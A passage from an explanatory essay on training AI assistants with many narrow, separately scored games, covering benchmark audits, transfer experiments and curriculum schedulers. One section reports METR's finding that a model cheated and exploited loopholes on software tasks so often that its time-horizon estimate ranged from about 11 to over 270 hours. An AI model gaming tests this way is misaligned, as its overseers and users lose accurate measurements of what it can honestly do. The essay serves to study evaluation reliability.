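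This result does not apply to a reward that can depend on the environment. If the scoring rule takes the branch as an input, it can assign separate numbers to "unlocked in London" and "unlocked in Leeds", which removes the contradiction. Separate games allow this because each has its own scoring function. Legg and Hutter's universal score also allows it, because every environment supplies its own rewards, as does a judge model that takes the branch as an input. The theorem rules out a common score that cannot distinguish the environments, but not every universal score. However, a universal score that needs a separate entry for every branch is not obviously simpler than a collection of narrow ones.

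The firm could also reward button presses, with a point for each press that follows the routine. This works in both branches, but the firm has to know the right press in advance instead of just rewarding the result it wants. The published proof covers only rewards that depend on the state (the current situation). The paper suggests, without proof, that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on actions.

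The paper also provides an efficient way to find a common reward when one exists. A program expresses each environment's requirements as linear inequalities and searches for a reward that satisfies them all. If the inequalities conflict, no common reward will work. A designer could use the program to check whether separate rewards can be merged without loss. However, it needs a complete description of every environment, which is realistic for a small grid but not for an office.

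### Audits of narrow tests

Software repair is one of the firm's four narrow games, and it looks like an ideal one. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, uses real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a report and changes the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some tests check that the fault is gone, and others check that everything else still works. Many of the original tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified.

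Many faults remained after this review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team verified any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the audited problems.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
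|---|---|---|
| The tests require a detail that the description does not mention | 35.5% | A test looks for a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses another name fails |
| The tests cover work that the description does not request | 18.8% | The tests cover three faults in a function, but the description mentions only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

OpenAI deliberately audited problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the 500, and the overall rate would be that low only if the other 362 had no flaws. Even 16% is high for a benchmark in which three experts had already approved each problem.

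Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. One set of tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 supplied it after recalling, in its reasoning, roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI concluded that models had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, and that this helped them with tests whose requirements the description left out. Scores on such tests therefore partly measure what a model remembers from training.

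OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. Leading models had improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on its 731 public tasks in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and this review found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks.

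This audit also looked for tests that were too lenient. The engineers chose low coverage, meaning that an incomplete repair could pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents and researcher chose it in 4.1%. Both kinds of error make a score less accurate, but they affect training differently. If no attempt can pass a task, all attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from it. Zeng and colleagues' training program discards such problems. A lenient test rewards unfinished work, so training makes unfinished work more likely.

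Even in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, a narrow score can be unreliable. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, usually a number or a formula, and gets one point if the answer is correct. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the total after human review at 42%, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed.

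Comparing two numbers is trivial, so most of these errors were presumably in the questions or the stored answers. Checking has less of an advantage over solving when someone must solve the problem before the checker can work. A Sudoku checker needs only the rules of the puzzle, but a FrontierMath checker needs a correct answer to compare with. Finding that answer takes a specialist hours or even days, and if the specialist makes a mistake, the checker will score answers incorrectly.

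SWE-bench has a related weakness. As OpenAI notes, a project's programmers wrote the tests to validate the particular change they had made. Such a test can easily reject a different but equally good repair. The audits are therefore stronger evidence against narrow games that grade answers by comparison with one known solution than against games such as Sudoku, where the rules define a correct answer. The firm's invoice game falls between these two kinds. It compares answers with a stored list, but the program that generates the ledger also generates the list, so no person has to solve the ledger first.

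### Rulings and test set-ups

A score can also depend on decisions that the rules leave open. METR tests AI systems on software tasks and estimates each system's *50% time horizon*, which is how long people need for tasks that the system completes half the time. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

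| How the cheating attempts count | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. METR normally counts an attempt that breaks the rules or exploits a loophole as a failure, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. That seems reasonable for a test of honest work, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly.

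Leaving the attempts out does not solve the problem either, because it removed the data for several of the longest tasks. The magazine R&D World reports that the confidence interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Even before the attempts were left out, only five of the suite's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

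Each of these tasks is a narrow game with its own score. Narrowness did not prevent the dispute, but it made the dispute easier to define. Readers can see the three ways of counting, compute the effect of each and decide which suits their purpose. If a judge model had given the same attempts undisclosed partial credit, readers would probably not have known there was a decision to make.

The software around a model can matter as much as the rules. A different *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game, raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. The harness behind the higher score preserved the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work.

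TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in this harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the other harness at maximum effort. Many reports, including TNW's first, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the older model had used the less helpful harness.

The older model's score was just as sensitive. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes enabling one setting that retains reasoning and another that condenses long conversations. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved a level beyond the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with both settings enabled.

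Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they measure the model with different sets of tools, so it matters which combination of model and tools counts as the player. The firm can settle this fairly easily by scoring its assistant with the software its staff will use. It would be much harder to settle for a measure of general intelligence, which is supposed to describe the model on its own.

### Repairing games one at a time

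The audits show that narrow scores are often wrong, but also that keeping them narrow makes repair easier, because someone can find, explain and fix an error without touching the rest. Epoch AI could correct or remove 147 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and leave the other 203 alone. An engineer can open the test that requires `get_annotation`, see why it is unfair, and delete the requirement.

Errors in a reward model are harder to isolate. If the model overrates flattering letters, no single line of code is responsible, and the usual fix is to retrain it on better examples. Retraining may also change how it scores budgets or travel plans, so the firm has to retest it on everything. A written rubric is easier to fix, since a designer can add a criterion that penalizes flattery. But if every task uses the same rubric, the change affects all of them.

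Repairing narrow games can take a lot of work. The review that produced SWE-bench Verified required about 5,100 assessments, and the later audit of 138 problems required at least 828 more. OpenAI says the work has become easier because AI systems can now inspect tests and failed attempts in far more detail than was practical before. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, human engineers identified faults that overlapped with those found by the AI-assisted review in 74% of the cases the review had flagged. A firm could use such a system to select suspicious games and have people make the final decision.

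The way games are produced also affects how much work it takes to fix them. Engineers who write tests by hand may have to fix each one separately. In a verifiable environment, one program generates all the problems and another checks all the answers. A mistake in either program can spoil thousands of problems, but correcting it once can fix them all.

The errors an audit finds depend on which cases it examines. OpenAI chose to audit the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified because a model kept failing them, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct work. Such a sample is less likely to include tests that accept bad work, because models pass them. To find those, the firm would also have to examine a sample of its assistant's successes, including some of the ledgers that got full marks.

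## Whether skill at many games adds up to the broad aim

Even if the firm fixes its four games so that every score is right, the games still leave out much of what makes an assistant useful. Many games can stand in for a broad aim only if training on them also improves what they don't test.

Training on the games can make the assistant better or worse overall, depending on how it affects the work the games don't cover. Suppose the games cover 40% of the assistant's work and training improves that part by 20 points out of 100. If the other 60% stays the same, the assistant improves by 0.4 × 20 = 8 points overall. If transfer improves the other 60% by 10 points, the overall gain is 8 + 0.6 × 10 = 14 points. But if the other 60% gets worse by 15 points, the overall change is 8 − 0.6 × 15 = −1 point, even though the assistant's score has risen in every game.

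The firm can raise the 40% by writing more games, but it will never write one for every situation. So the question is how far skill at the games extends to other situations, and whether it extends further as the firm adds games.

### Agents trained on a universe of games

AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go, but had to train separately for each. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes an attempt to train agents to play games they had never seen. The agents played in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world of ramps, blocks and coloured objects. An XLand task combines a landscape, a game and the other players. The game gives each player a goal built from simple relations, such as holding a yellow sphere or seeing the opponent, joined by "and", "or" and "not". A round lasts two minutes, and a player earns a point for every time step in which its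 goal is met.

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues calculate in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* that the about 200 available relations allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games, so an agent can practise only a tiny fraction of them.

Stooke, Mahajan and their team wanted agents that fail completely in few games, are competent in many, and have broad rather than narrow ability. They argue that a single number can't measure all three qualities. They divide an agent's score in each game by the best score that a mix of existing agents can achieve, then sort the results from lowest to highest and record the score at every percentile from 0 to 50. One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at every one of these percentiles and higher at one or more.

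For example, suppose a specialist scores 100% in four games out of ten and zero in the other six, while a generalist scores 30% in nine games and zero in one. The specialist has the higher average, 40% against 27%. But the lower half of its results is all zeros, so the XLand measure ranks the generalist higher. A third agent that scores 20% in all ten games does better than the generalist at the lowest percentile but worse at higher ones, so the measure ranks neither above the other.

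This method only partly avoids a single objective. The researchers had to pick one agent from each generation to teach the next, and they chose it by one number. In the first two generations, this was the share of tasks in which the agent scored at all, and afterwards it was the agent's score at the 10th percentile. The percentiles also don't show which games produced which results, so the mix of test games still determines how much each kind of game counts.

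Ordinary training on a fixed mix of tasks did not produce capable agents, so Stooke and colleagues had a program select tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at each stage. When they removed only this selection, the score at the 10th percentile fell by about 65%.

With this selection, the agents did well on tasks kept out of training. Each agent in the fifth and last generation had played about 700,000 different games.

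| Result on held-out tasks | After two generations | After five generations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks in which the agent scored at all | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

A score of 100% matches the level of the best mix of a fixed set of reference players, and the final agent beat that level in more than half the games. In the remaining 5% of tasks, people could not score either. The agent also averaged 585 points out of 900 in 42 games the researchers designed by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

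These results show that skill can carry over to new games made from familiar parts. In XLand's version of capture the flag, the flag is a cube that has to be on a floor of the right colour. The agent had never played it, but it had practised with cubes, floors and the relation "on", and it received its goal in the notation it already knew. The researchers excluded games and landscapes that closely resembled the test tasks from training, which makes the test stricter than a random split. Still, every test took place inside XLand, so the results don't show how the agent would do elsewhere.

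About half an hour of extra training greatly improved the agents' performance on a new, complex task, while agents trained from scratch often failed to learn it at all. Broad practice may therefore be valuable to a firm even where skill does not carry over directly. It makes the next game quicker to learn, but the firm would still need a score for that game.

### Four hundred environments for language models

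Zeng and colleagues asked a similar question about language models, using the 400 verifiable environments whose checkers the previous section described. Training draws each environment equally often, and each has its own difficulty level. In the sorting environment, a higher level means a longer list. An environment moves up a level when the model gets at least 90% of attempts right at the current top level. Problems come from no more than four neighbouring levels at a time.

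Each environment needs its own difficulty levels because the environments differ so much. After 400 training steps on 256 environments, the top levels ranged from 0 to 12, so in some environments the model had not yet mastered the easiest problems. Training on a fixed range from 0 to 20 in every environment gave consistently worse results.

To measure transfer, the researchers set aside 50 environments at random and generated 50 problems from each. They built four training sets from the rest, each containing the one before it. The first contained only multiplication. The second added division, sorting and EuclidGame. The third had 16 environments, including finding shortest paths and finding the route that visits every point once, and the fourth had 256. They trained four models on each set, three with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 7 billion.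 All four models did better on the held-out environments as the training set grew.

This is good evidence that the variety of problems matters separately from their quantity, because the model trained on multiplication had an unlimited supply of problems. But the experiment used only one selection of games at each size. A different set of 16 might have done better or worse, so it is hard to separate the effect of the number of games from that of the choice of games.

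Some held-out games also closely resembled training games. The held-out set included CountdownClose, MinimumSpanningTree and SubgraphIsomorphism, while the 256 training games included CountdownEqual, MinimumWeightedSpanningTree and GraphIsomorphism. A random split almost guarantees such pairs when the same people write all 400 games. A larger training set is more likely to contain a game similar to each test game, so some of the improvement between 16 and 256 games could come from better coverage of the same families of puzzles. To rule this out, a test would have to hold out whole families, such as every game about networks of points and connections.

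### Gains on other people's tests

Benchmarks made by other people are a better check. Zeng and colleagues started with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model whose developers had trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, logic, science and instruction following until it almost stopped improving. That training had taken over 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 AI processors. Zeng and colleagues then compared two ways of training the model further.

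| Further training | H100 hours | Average gain on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 environments | About 1,100 | 3.37 points |
| The original problems | 3,600 | 0.49 points |

The environments were not designed to resemble the benchmarks, so this is real transfer. But the comparison mainly shows that new games help a model that has exhausted its old problems. The control model received no new material, so we can't tell from this result whether games are better than, for example, new mathematics problems.

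In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues took a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning for reasoning and trained one copy on the 400 environments and another on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. The copy trained on the environments scored about two points higher on average. It did better on programming, logic and two of the mathematics benchmarks, and about equally well on the two sets of questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

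Four of the six benchmarks test mathematics, so mathematics makes up two-thirds of these averages. A firm evaluating an office assistant would be unlikely to give mathematics that much weight.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) got a more mixed result with the same environments. In *SCALER*, they used a language model to turn programming problems into 2,739 environments automatically. They trained two small models on these, on Zeng and colleagues' environments, and on two ordinary collections of mathematics problems. They tested the models on three mathematics benchmarks, the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and the reasoning test BBEH.

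| Training material | 1.7B model: average | 1.7B model: BBEH | 4B model: average | 4B model: BBEH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 3.3 | 35.9 | 8.1 |
| DeepMath-103K | 39.1 | 9.6 | 51.1 | 12.8 |
| MATH-7.5k | 38.9 | 6.1 | 52.0 | 10.0 |
| Environments from Zeng and colleagues | 37.8 | 11.3 | 53.5 | 16.5 |
| Environments from Xu and colleagues | 40.2 | 11.7 | 54.3 | 14.6 |

Zeng and colleagues' games did worse than either collection of mathematics problems on the smaller model, but better than both on the larger one. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the reversal makes it risky to assume that any of these results hold for the much larger models that firms use.

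The differences between training materials are also small compared with the effect of training itself, which raised the average by at least 12 points with every kind of material. Mathematics problems alone raised the smaller model's MMLU-Pro score from 33.3 to 49.6, although MMLU-Pro covers many other subjects. Some of that gain may come from learning to finish an answer in the required form, since these models had not been trained to answer questions. Even so, transfer between checkable tasks does not require hundreds of different games.

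The two collections of games did have a clear advantage with both models on BBEH, which tests logical reasoning. Many of the games are logical and algorithmic puzzles, so this result fits the modest view that skill transfers most to tasks that resemble the games.

Xu and colleagues also varied the number of environments, using 8, 64, 512 and all 2,739, and both models performed better with more. The environments' lead over the mathematics problems in DeepMath-103K is less certain. The training program replaces an environment after the model has failed it completely, or has stayed at its highest level, for five steps in a row. Changing five to ten lowered the smaller model's average from 40.2 to 38.1. That drop is larger than the lead of about one point over DeepMath-103K, so changing this one setting could reverse which training set scores higher.

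### Combining games instead of adding more

An office task usually takes several steps, each depending on the one before. For example, the assistant might find a mismatch in a ledger, work out which supplier caused it and ask that supplier for a corrected invoice. Practising each step separately may not teach the assistant to do them in sequence. Ying and colleagues' tests on popular games support this concern, since models did much worse when a game required several abilities at once.

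Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built such sequences automatically in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*. Their method joins two environments whenever the output of one has the right form to be the input of the other. Suppose one game sorts a list in ascending order and another takes the differences between neighbouring numbers. Given 7, 2, 4, the first produces 2, 4, 7, and the second then produces 2, 3. Because a program can carry out every step, it can also check them all. The combined game can itself become part of a longer one.

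The method turns each combination into one of four kinds of problem:

- *Sequential*: the model carries out the steps in order and reports every result. The reward is the share of steps it completes before its first mistake, so a mistake at the fourth of five steps earns 3/5.
- *Parallel*: the model solves several unrelated problems in one response, and the reward is the share it gets right.
- *Sort*: the model sees the first list, the final result and the steps in scrambled order, and has to find an order that works. In the example, taking differences first would give −5, 2, so only one order is right.
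- *Select*: the model also has to leave out steps that do not belong.

Xiang, Tang and their team compared training on separate games with training on combinations, using the same number of problems for both. They averaged results over tests of programming, mathematics, puzzles, long documents and instruction following.

| Training games | 4B model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 48.2 |
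| 50 separate games | 50.2 | – |
| 300 separate games | 50.4 | 48.8 |
| Combinations of 50 games | 50.8 | 50.2 |
| Combinations of 300 games | 51.9 | 51.3 |

Combinations of 50 games did at least as well as 300 separate games. Going from 50 to 300 separate games raised the 4B model's average by only 0.2 points, which suggests that skill does not grow steadily with the number of games. With 50 games, the model may already have learned most of what separate games can teach.

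The comparison is not quite even, because the models trained on combined problems probably got more practice and used more computing for the same number of problems. Each combined problem contains several smaller ones, up to 12 in the main experiments, and requires longer responses. Longer chains also did not keep improving results. With *sequential* combinations alone, the 4B model averaged 50.8 with chains of two games, 51.2 with five and 50.7 with six.

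The results also include a few signs of negative transfer. Training on 300 separate games lowered the 14B model's score for instruction following from 70.6 to 69.3 and for programming from 47.2 to 46.9. For the 4B model, 50 separate games raised the programming score from 32.4 to 32.7, but 300 lowered it to 31.5. Drops this small could be chance, and the second 14B model in the study, Qwen3-14B, improved on every test. But the average rose in all these cases, so the drops show up only in the scores for individual tests.

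The firm also could not detect such losses from its game scores. The 4B model's reward rose faster and stayed higher when it trained on separate games than when it trained on combinations. But its benchmark scores soon stopped improving with separate games, while they kept improving until the end of training with combinations. Rising scores in the invoice and travel games would therefore be a poor measure of how useful the firm's assistant was becoming.

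### The parts of the office job that this evidence reaches

Together these experiments are fairly strong evidence of transfer among tasks with checkable answers. They are much weaker evidence for the broad aim, because the benchmarks also have checkable answers. Even IFEval, the instruction-following test, uses instructions that a program can check were followed, such as a minimum number of words.

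| Part of the assistant's job | Closest evidence | What the evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and program repair | Mathematics and programming benchmarks | Mostly gains of a few points, with small losses in programming |
| Following a written brief | IFEval, 14B models | From a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 4.0 |
| Working from long documents | LongBench-v2, 14B models | Gains of 1.2 to 3.5 points |
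| Dealing with suppliers | XLand games with other players | Good results in new games, but without any conversation |
| Writing, advice, honesty and discretion | None in these experiments | Unknown |

The last row contains much of what the firm means by "useful", including the colleague who asks for the salary file and the manager whose plan won't work. Zeng and colleagues leave tasks such as creative writing and long research reports to future work, because no program can define the reward. Producing games automatically may widen this gap. Xu and colleagues' program kept only problems with exactly one correct output, which had to be a number, a list or a piece of text, so generating more games this way would not add any requests for advice.

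There are reasons to expect some transfer to this last group. Xiang and colleagues compared individual responses and found that the model trained on combinations was better at keeping track of intermediate results, rejecting a rule that failed an earlier example, and checking a total by a second method. An assistant with those habits might notice that a manager's plan uses the same budget twice. But the paper presents only three cases, all of them mathematics or puzzles.

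The manager also needs the assistant to decide whether to mention a fault it has noticed, how plainly, and to whom. None of the puzzles rewards that decision, so a model could become much better at finding faults without becoming any more willing to report them.

XLand offers a little evidence about conduct. DeepMind placed agents in games where players can gain by cooperating or by exploiting each other. As training progressed, the agents seemed to cooperate more with copies of themselves, though DeepMind cautions that the behaviour often looked accidental. Cooperation can also help a player score in these games, whereas the assistant may have to protect the salary file when nothing rewards it for doing so.

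The results may not hold for larger models, since the language models in these experiments had only 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models may transfer more because they connect tasks that small models treat as unrelated, or they may gain less because they already have the habits that the puzzles teach. A model's ability can matter a lot even within the tested range. The 4B model earned almost no reward on the *select* problems, so Xiang and colleagues used them only with the 14B models.

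### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether more games bring an assistant closer to the broad aim, someone would have to add games and measure, as their number grows, behaviour that people value but no game scores. The firm could run a version of this test itself.

To test whether skill at many games adds up to the broad aim, a developer would first write several hundred office situations that appear in none of the games, such as requests for confidential files, flawed plans, clashing deadlines and letters to upset customers. It would then train copies of one model on 4, 16, 64 and 256 games, using the same amount of computing for each. Experienced staff would judge the replies without knowing which copy wrote them. They would need to know the facts of each case, because a flattering reply to a weak plan can easily look helpful to someone who hasn't read the plan.

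Some precautions follow from the weaknesses of the existing studies:

- The firm should draw several different sets of games at each size, so that one lucky selection does not decide the result.
- It should keep whole families of games out of some training sets, to distinguish broad skill from practice on close relatives.
- One copy should train on ordinary problems instead of games, since mathematics problems alone produced a good deal of transfer.
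- The firm should report each kind of situation separately, because a better average could hide a greater readiness to hand over the salary file.
- It should not use the results to choose games, or the situations would become another target for training.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If staff found 60% of one copy's replies acceptable and 70% of another's, the firm would need about 350 replies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a gain of one to three points, like most of those on the benchmarks, would take thousands of replies from each.

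If the share of acceptable replies rose steadily from 4 games to 256, including in situations unlike any game, the firm would have good reason to keep adding games. If the share levelled off at 16 games, more games would help only with the tasks they contain, and the firm would need another way to teach discretion and candour. If the share fell while the game scores rose, each new game would be doing harm that its own score did not measure.

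## Whether a scheduler can choose games without a universal score

The experiment described above would take months of work to show whether the firm's games had made the assistant more useful, and a scheduler has to choose the next game long before then. Researchers have built several schedulers that use no measure of overall usefulness. The simplest needs only a list of games, while the most elaborate estimates how practice at each game affects all the others.

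### Equal shares

Uniform choice gives every game the same chance of being picked next. Zeng and colleagues drew their 400 environments this way. The scheduler needs no information about the model or the aim. Equal chances are still weights, though, and they depend entirely on which games are on the list.

Uniform choice also wastes practice. Once the assistant reconciles every ledger correctly, it learns nothing from another one, but the invoice game still takes up a quarter of the rounds. Zeng and colleagues reduce this waste by making each environment harder as the model improves. Other developers shift practice towards the games the model is currently learning most from.

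### Choosing games as a bandit problem

Such schedulers often treat the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines and must play each one to find out how well it pays. Trying them all costs money, but staying with the best one so far may mean missing a better one. In training, each game is a machine, and the reward is how much the model learns from a round. The rewards change as the model improves, so the scheduler has to keep returning to games that seemed less useful earlier.

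A scheduler can estimate the payout from a game's own scores. One estimate is learning progress, which Schaul also considered. Another is the *advantage*, which a common training algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) calculates anyway. GRPO has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

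Suppose the model attempts a ledger eight times and a program marks each attempt 1 or 0. If four attempts pass, every advantage is 1 or −1, so the *mean absolute advantage*, the average size ignoring signs, is 1. It is about 0.66 if only one attempt passes, and 0 if all pass or all fail. It is therefore highest for games the model wins about half the time, and zero for games it has mastered or cannot do at all.

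A large advantage means that a game can change the model a great deal, but not necessarily for the better. If a simulated supplier accepted or refused offers at random, about half the assistant's attempts would succeed whatever it wrote. The mean absolute advantage would stay high, so a scheduler that used it to choose games would keep choosing this one, even though the assistant could learn nothing useful from it.

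To avoid this, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, combine the two estimates:

utility = (1 + normalised progress) × mean absolute advantage.

Their scheduler, also called PAC, fits a straight line to each game's average reward over the last 16 training steps and takes its slope. It then divides the slope by the total size of all the games' slopes to get the normalised progress. Three of the firm's games might look like this:

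| Game | Mean absolute advantage | Slope | Normalised progress | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Invoices | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Travel | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Advantage alone would favour negotiation, where the assistant's results vary widely but are not improving. PAC puts invoices slightly ahead.

PAC chooses games by *Thompson sampling*, which represents the estimate for each game as a bell curve, centred on the estimated utility and wider when that estimate is less certain. For every prompt in a batch, PAC draws a random value from each curve and picks the game with the highest draw. If each curve had a standard deviation of 0.39, roughly the value PAC's published settings maintain when all games get equal practice, negotiation would get about 42% of the prompts, invoices 53% and travel 5%. Playing a game narrows its curve, but PAC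 also widens every curve a little after each step so that a neglected game eventually gets another chance. For the first 50 steps, PAC chooses uniformly because it has too little information to favour any game.

Even this scheduler contains some hidden weights. A game's scale does not affect the advantage, since GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but it does affect the slope. If the firm marked the travel game on a scale five times as long, that game's slope would be 0.05, and normalised progress for invoices would fall from 0.75 to 0.375. The utility of invoices would then be about 0.69 and negotiation would rank first, so changing the units of one game would reverse the order of two others.

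### How PAC compares with random choice

Yu and colleagues tested PAC on two collections of tasks. One had three kinds of puzzle at three levels of difficulty, with a harder fourth level for the final test. The other combined mathematics, programming and logic. With every model, PAC had a higher average than random sampling over three runs of each.

| Tasks | Model size | Random sampling | PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
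| Puzzles | 3B | 25.5 | 30.2 |
| Puzzles | 7B | 33.1 | 36.9 |
| Mathematics, programming and logic | 7B | 43.5 | 51.7 |
| Mathematics, programming and logic | 32B | 55.6 | 60.0 |

Rearranging the same practice produced real gains, but the averages don't show how they varied by subject. The results by subject for the 7B model show where its eight-point gain came from. They include SEC, an earlier scheduler that follows only the mean absolute advantage.

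| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 45.0 | 21.7 | 64.0 | 43.5 |
| SEC | 35.2 | 21.4 | 85.1 | 47.2 |
| PAC | 44.6 | 21.8 | 88.8 | 51.7 |
| A separate model for each subject | 51.4 | 25.0 | 93.1 | 56.5 |

PAC's whole lead over random sampling came from logic, which consisted of puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. After the first 50 steps, PAC raised the share of these puzzles from a third to about 60% because the model was learning them quickly, although no one had set it to favor them. It then cut the share to about a quarter once the model had nearly mastered them.

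SEC has a higher average than random sampling because it scored 21 points higher in logic and only 10 points lower in mathematics. If mathematics counted for a little more than twice as much as each of the other subjects, random sampling would have the higher average. SEC had no information about which losses would matter to the developers.

With the 32B model, the gain was mainly in mathematics and logic. Close to half of it came from one mathematics test, on which the model scored 64.8 after random sampling. That baseline is oddly low, since the 7B model scored 72.7 on the same test after random sampling, and it may explain part of the gain.

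PAC's performance also depends on how many past steps it uses. In the puzzle experiment with the 3B model, a window of 16 steps gave an average of 30.2 and one of 32 steps gave 29.6. Windows of 4 and 256 steps gave 23.8 and 24.0, both worse than choosing at random. A short window makes PAC follow chance fluctuations, and a long one makes it follow progress that has already stopped. These experiments had at most nine games, all with checkable answers, so it is unclear how well PAC would work with hundreds of games or with noisier scores from a judge model.

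### Schedulers that look at other games

PAC measures each game separately. If practice at invoices harms performance at negotiation, PAC can detect the harm only later, when negotiation scores change. Other schedulers are designed to measure such effects directly.

*Omni-Thinker* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7B model on programming, mathematics, general questions and creative writing. A judge model compared pieces of creative writing, and programs checked the other answers. The model finished each subject before starting the next. The order mattered because later training can undo what earlier training achieved, so Li and colleagues chose it by estimating how training on each subject affects performance on the others.

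Some of these effects were large and one-sided. Training on general questions alone lowered the model's writing score from 74.2 to 63.0, while training on writing alone left its score on general questions almost unchanged. It therefore makes sense to train on writing after general questions, so that the writing score can recover. The scheduler compared every pair of subjects in this way and chose the order programming, mathematics, general questions, writing. Training in this order produced higher scores than mixing the four subjects together: 60.4 against 54.8 in mathematics, 35.4 against 32.1 in programming, 52.2 against 48.8 on general questions and 84.2 against 83.0 in writing.

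The method assumes that transfer stays constant throughout training, but it may change. Li and colleagues found that training on creative writing made the model's word choices less predictable in every subject, including those with only one right answer. The effect of training on a subject may therefore depend on what the model was trained on before.

The best order also depends on how much each subject matters. Suppose invoice training lowers the assistant's negotiation score by 5 points, negotiation training lowers its invoice score by 3, and whichever game comes last does not suffer. Playing invoices first loses 3 points and playing negotiation first loses 5, so invoices should come first. But if the firm cares twice as much about invoices, the weighted losses become 6 and 5, and negotiation should come first. Li and colleagues' method looks for the order with the highest weighted total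 across subjects, though their experiment weighted the four subjects equally. They also measured transfer by test performance, so their scheduler used information about the final tests, while PAC used only training results.

Comparing the gradients of different games is a way to estimate transfer with less compute. *HarnessBandit* (Wei, Tu and colleagues, 2026) did this for six harnesses. All six used the same tasks, so the scheduler was choosing an interface rather than a game, but the method could apply to either. After each step, the scheduler calculated the *cosine* between the current harness's gradient and recent gradients from the others. A cosine of 1 means that two gradients point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposed. The scheduler then chose which harness to favour using the average cosine and the mean absolute advantage, weighted equally.

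A 2B model trained this way scored 50.6 out of 100 on new tasks in a familiar harness. The same model scored 33.1 after training on a mixture of all six, which was no better than before training. In an unfamiliar harness, the model trained this way averaged 55.6, compared with 51.0 after training on the mixture and 53.4 before training.

These gains can't safely be credited to the scheduler. It used one harness for each training step, while the comparison mixed several harnesses in each step. Wei and colleagues did not test single-harness steps in equal rotation, and they reported only one run. The scheduler also visited each harness 21 to 32 times, close to the roughly 25 visits that equal rotation would have given. The gradients of different harnesses showed little consistent relation, with cosines that mostly fluctuated around zero.

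### Learning fast and learning what matters

All these methods can improve training, but they rank games by how much the model is learning or by how much training on one game improves performance on others. Neither criterion measures whether a skill is worth having for the firm. Wei and colleagues say they ultimately care about performance on held-out tasks, and that their two measurements are easier-to-obtain substitutes for it.

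In the firm's earlier trial of four games, scores rose fastest in the complaints and supplier games, but only the invoice and travel games helped with the validation tasks. A scheduler that followed progress would therefore have favoured the two games that didn't help.

Measuring transfer between games helps only if the other games represent what the firm wants. If nine of its ten games involve bookkeeping, practice at one of them will probably help the other eight, so a scheduler that ranks games by transfer will rank it well above negotiation.

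### Games scored by surprise

The fullest attempt to say which games are worth playing begins with a particular kind of game. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and *cross-entropy* turns this probability into a measure of surprise:

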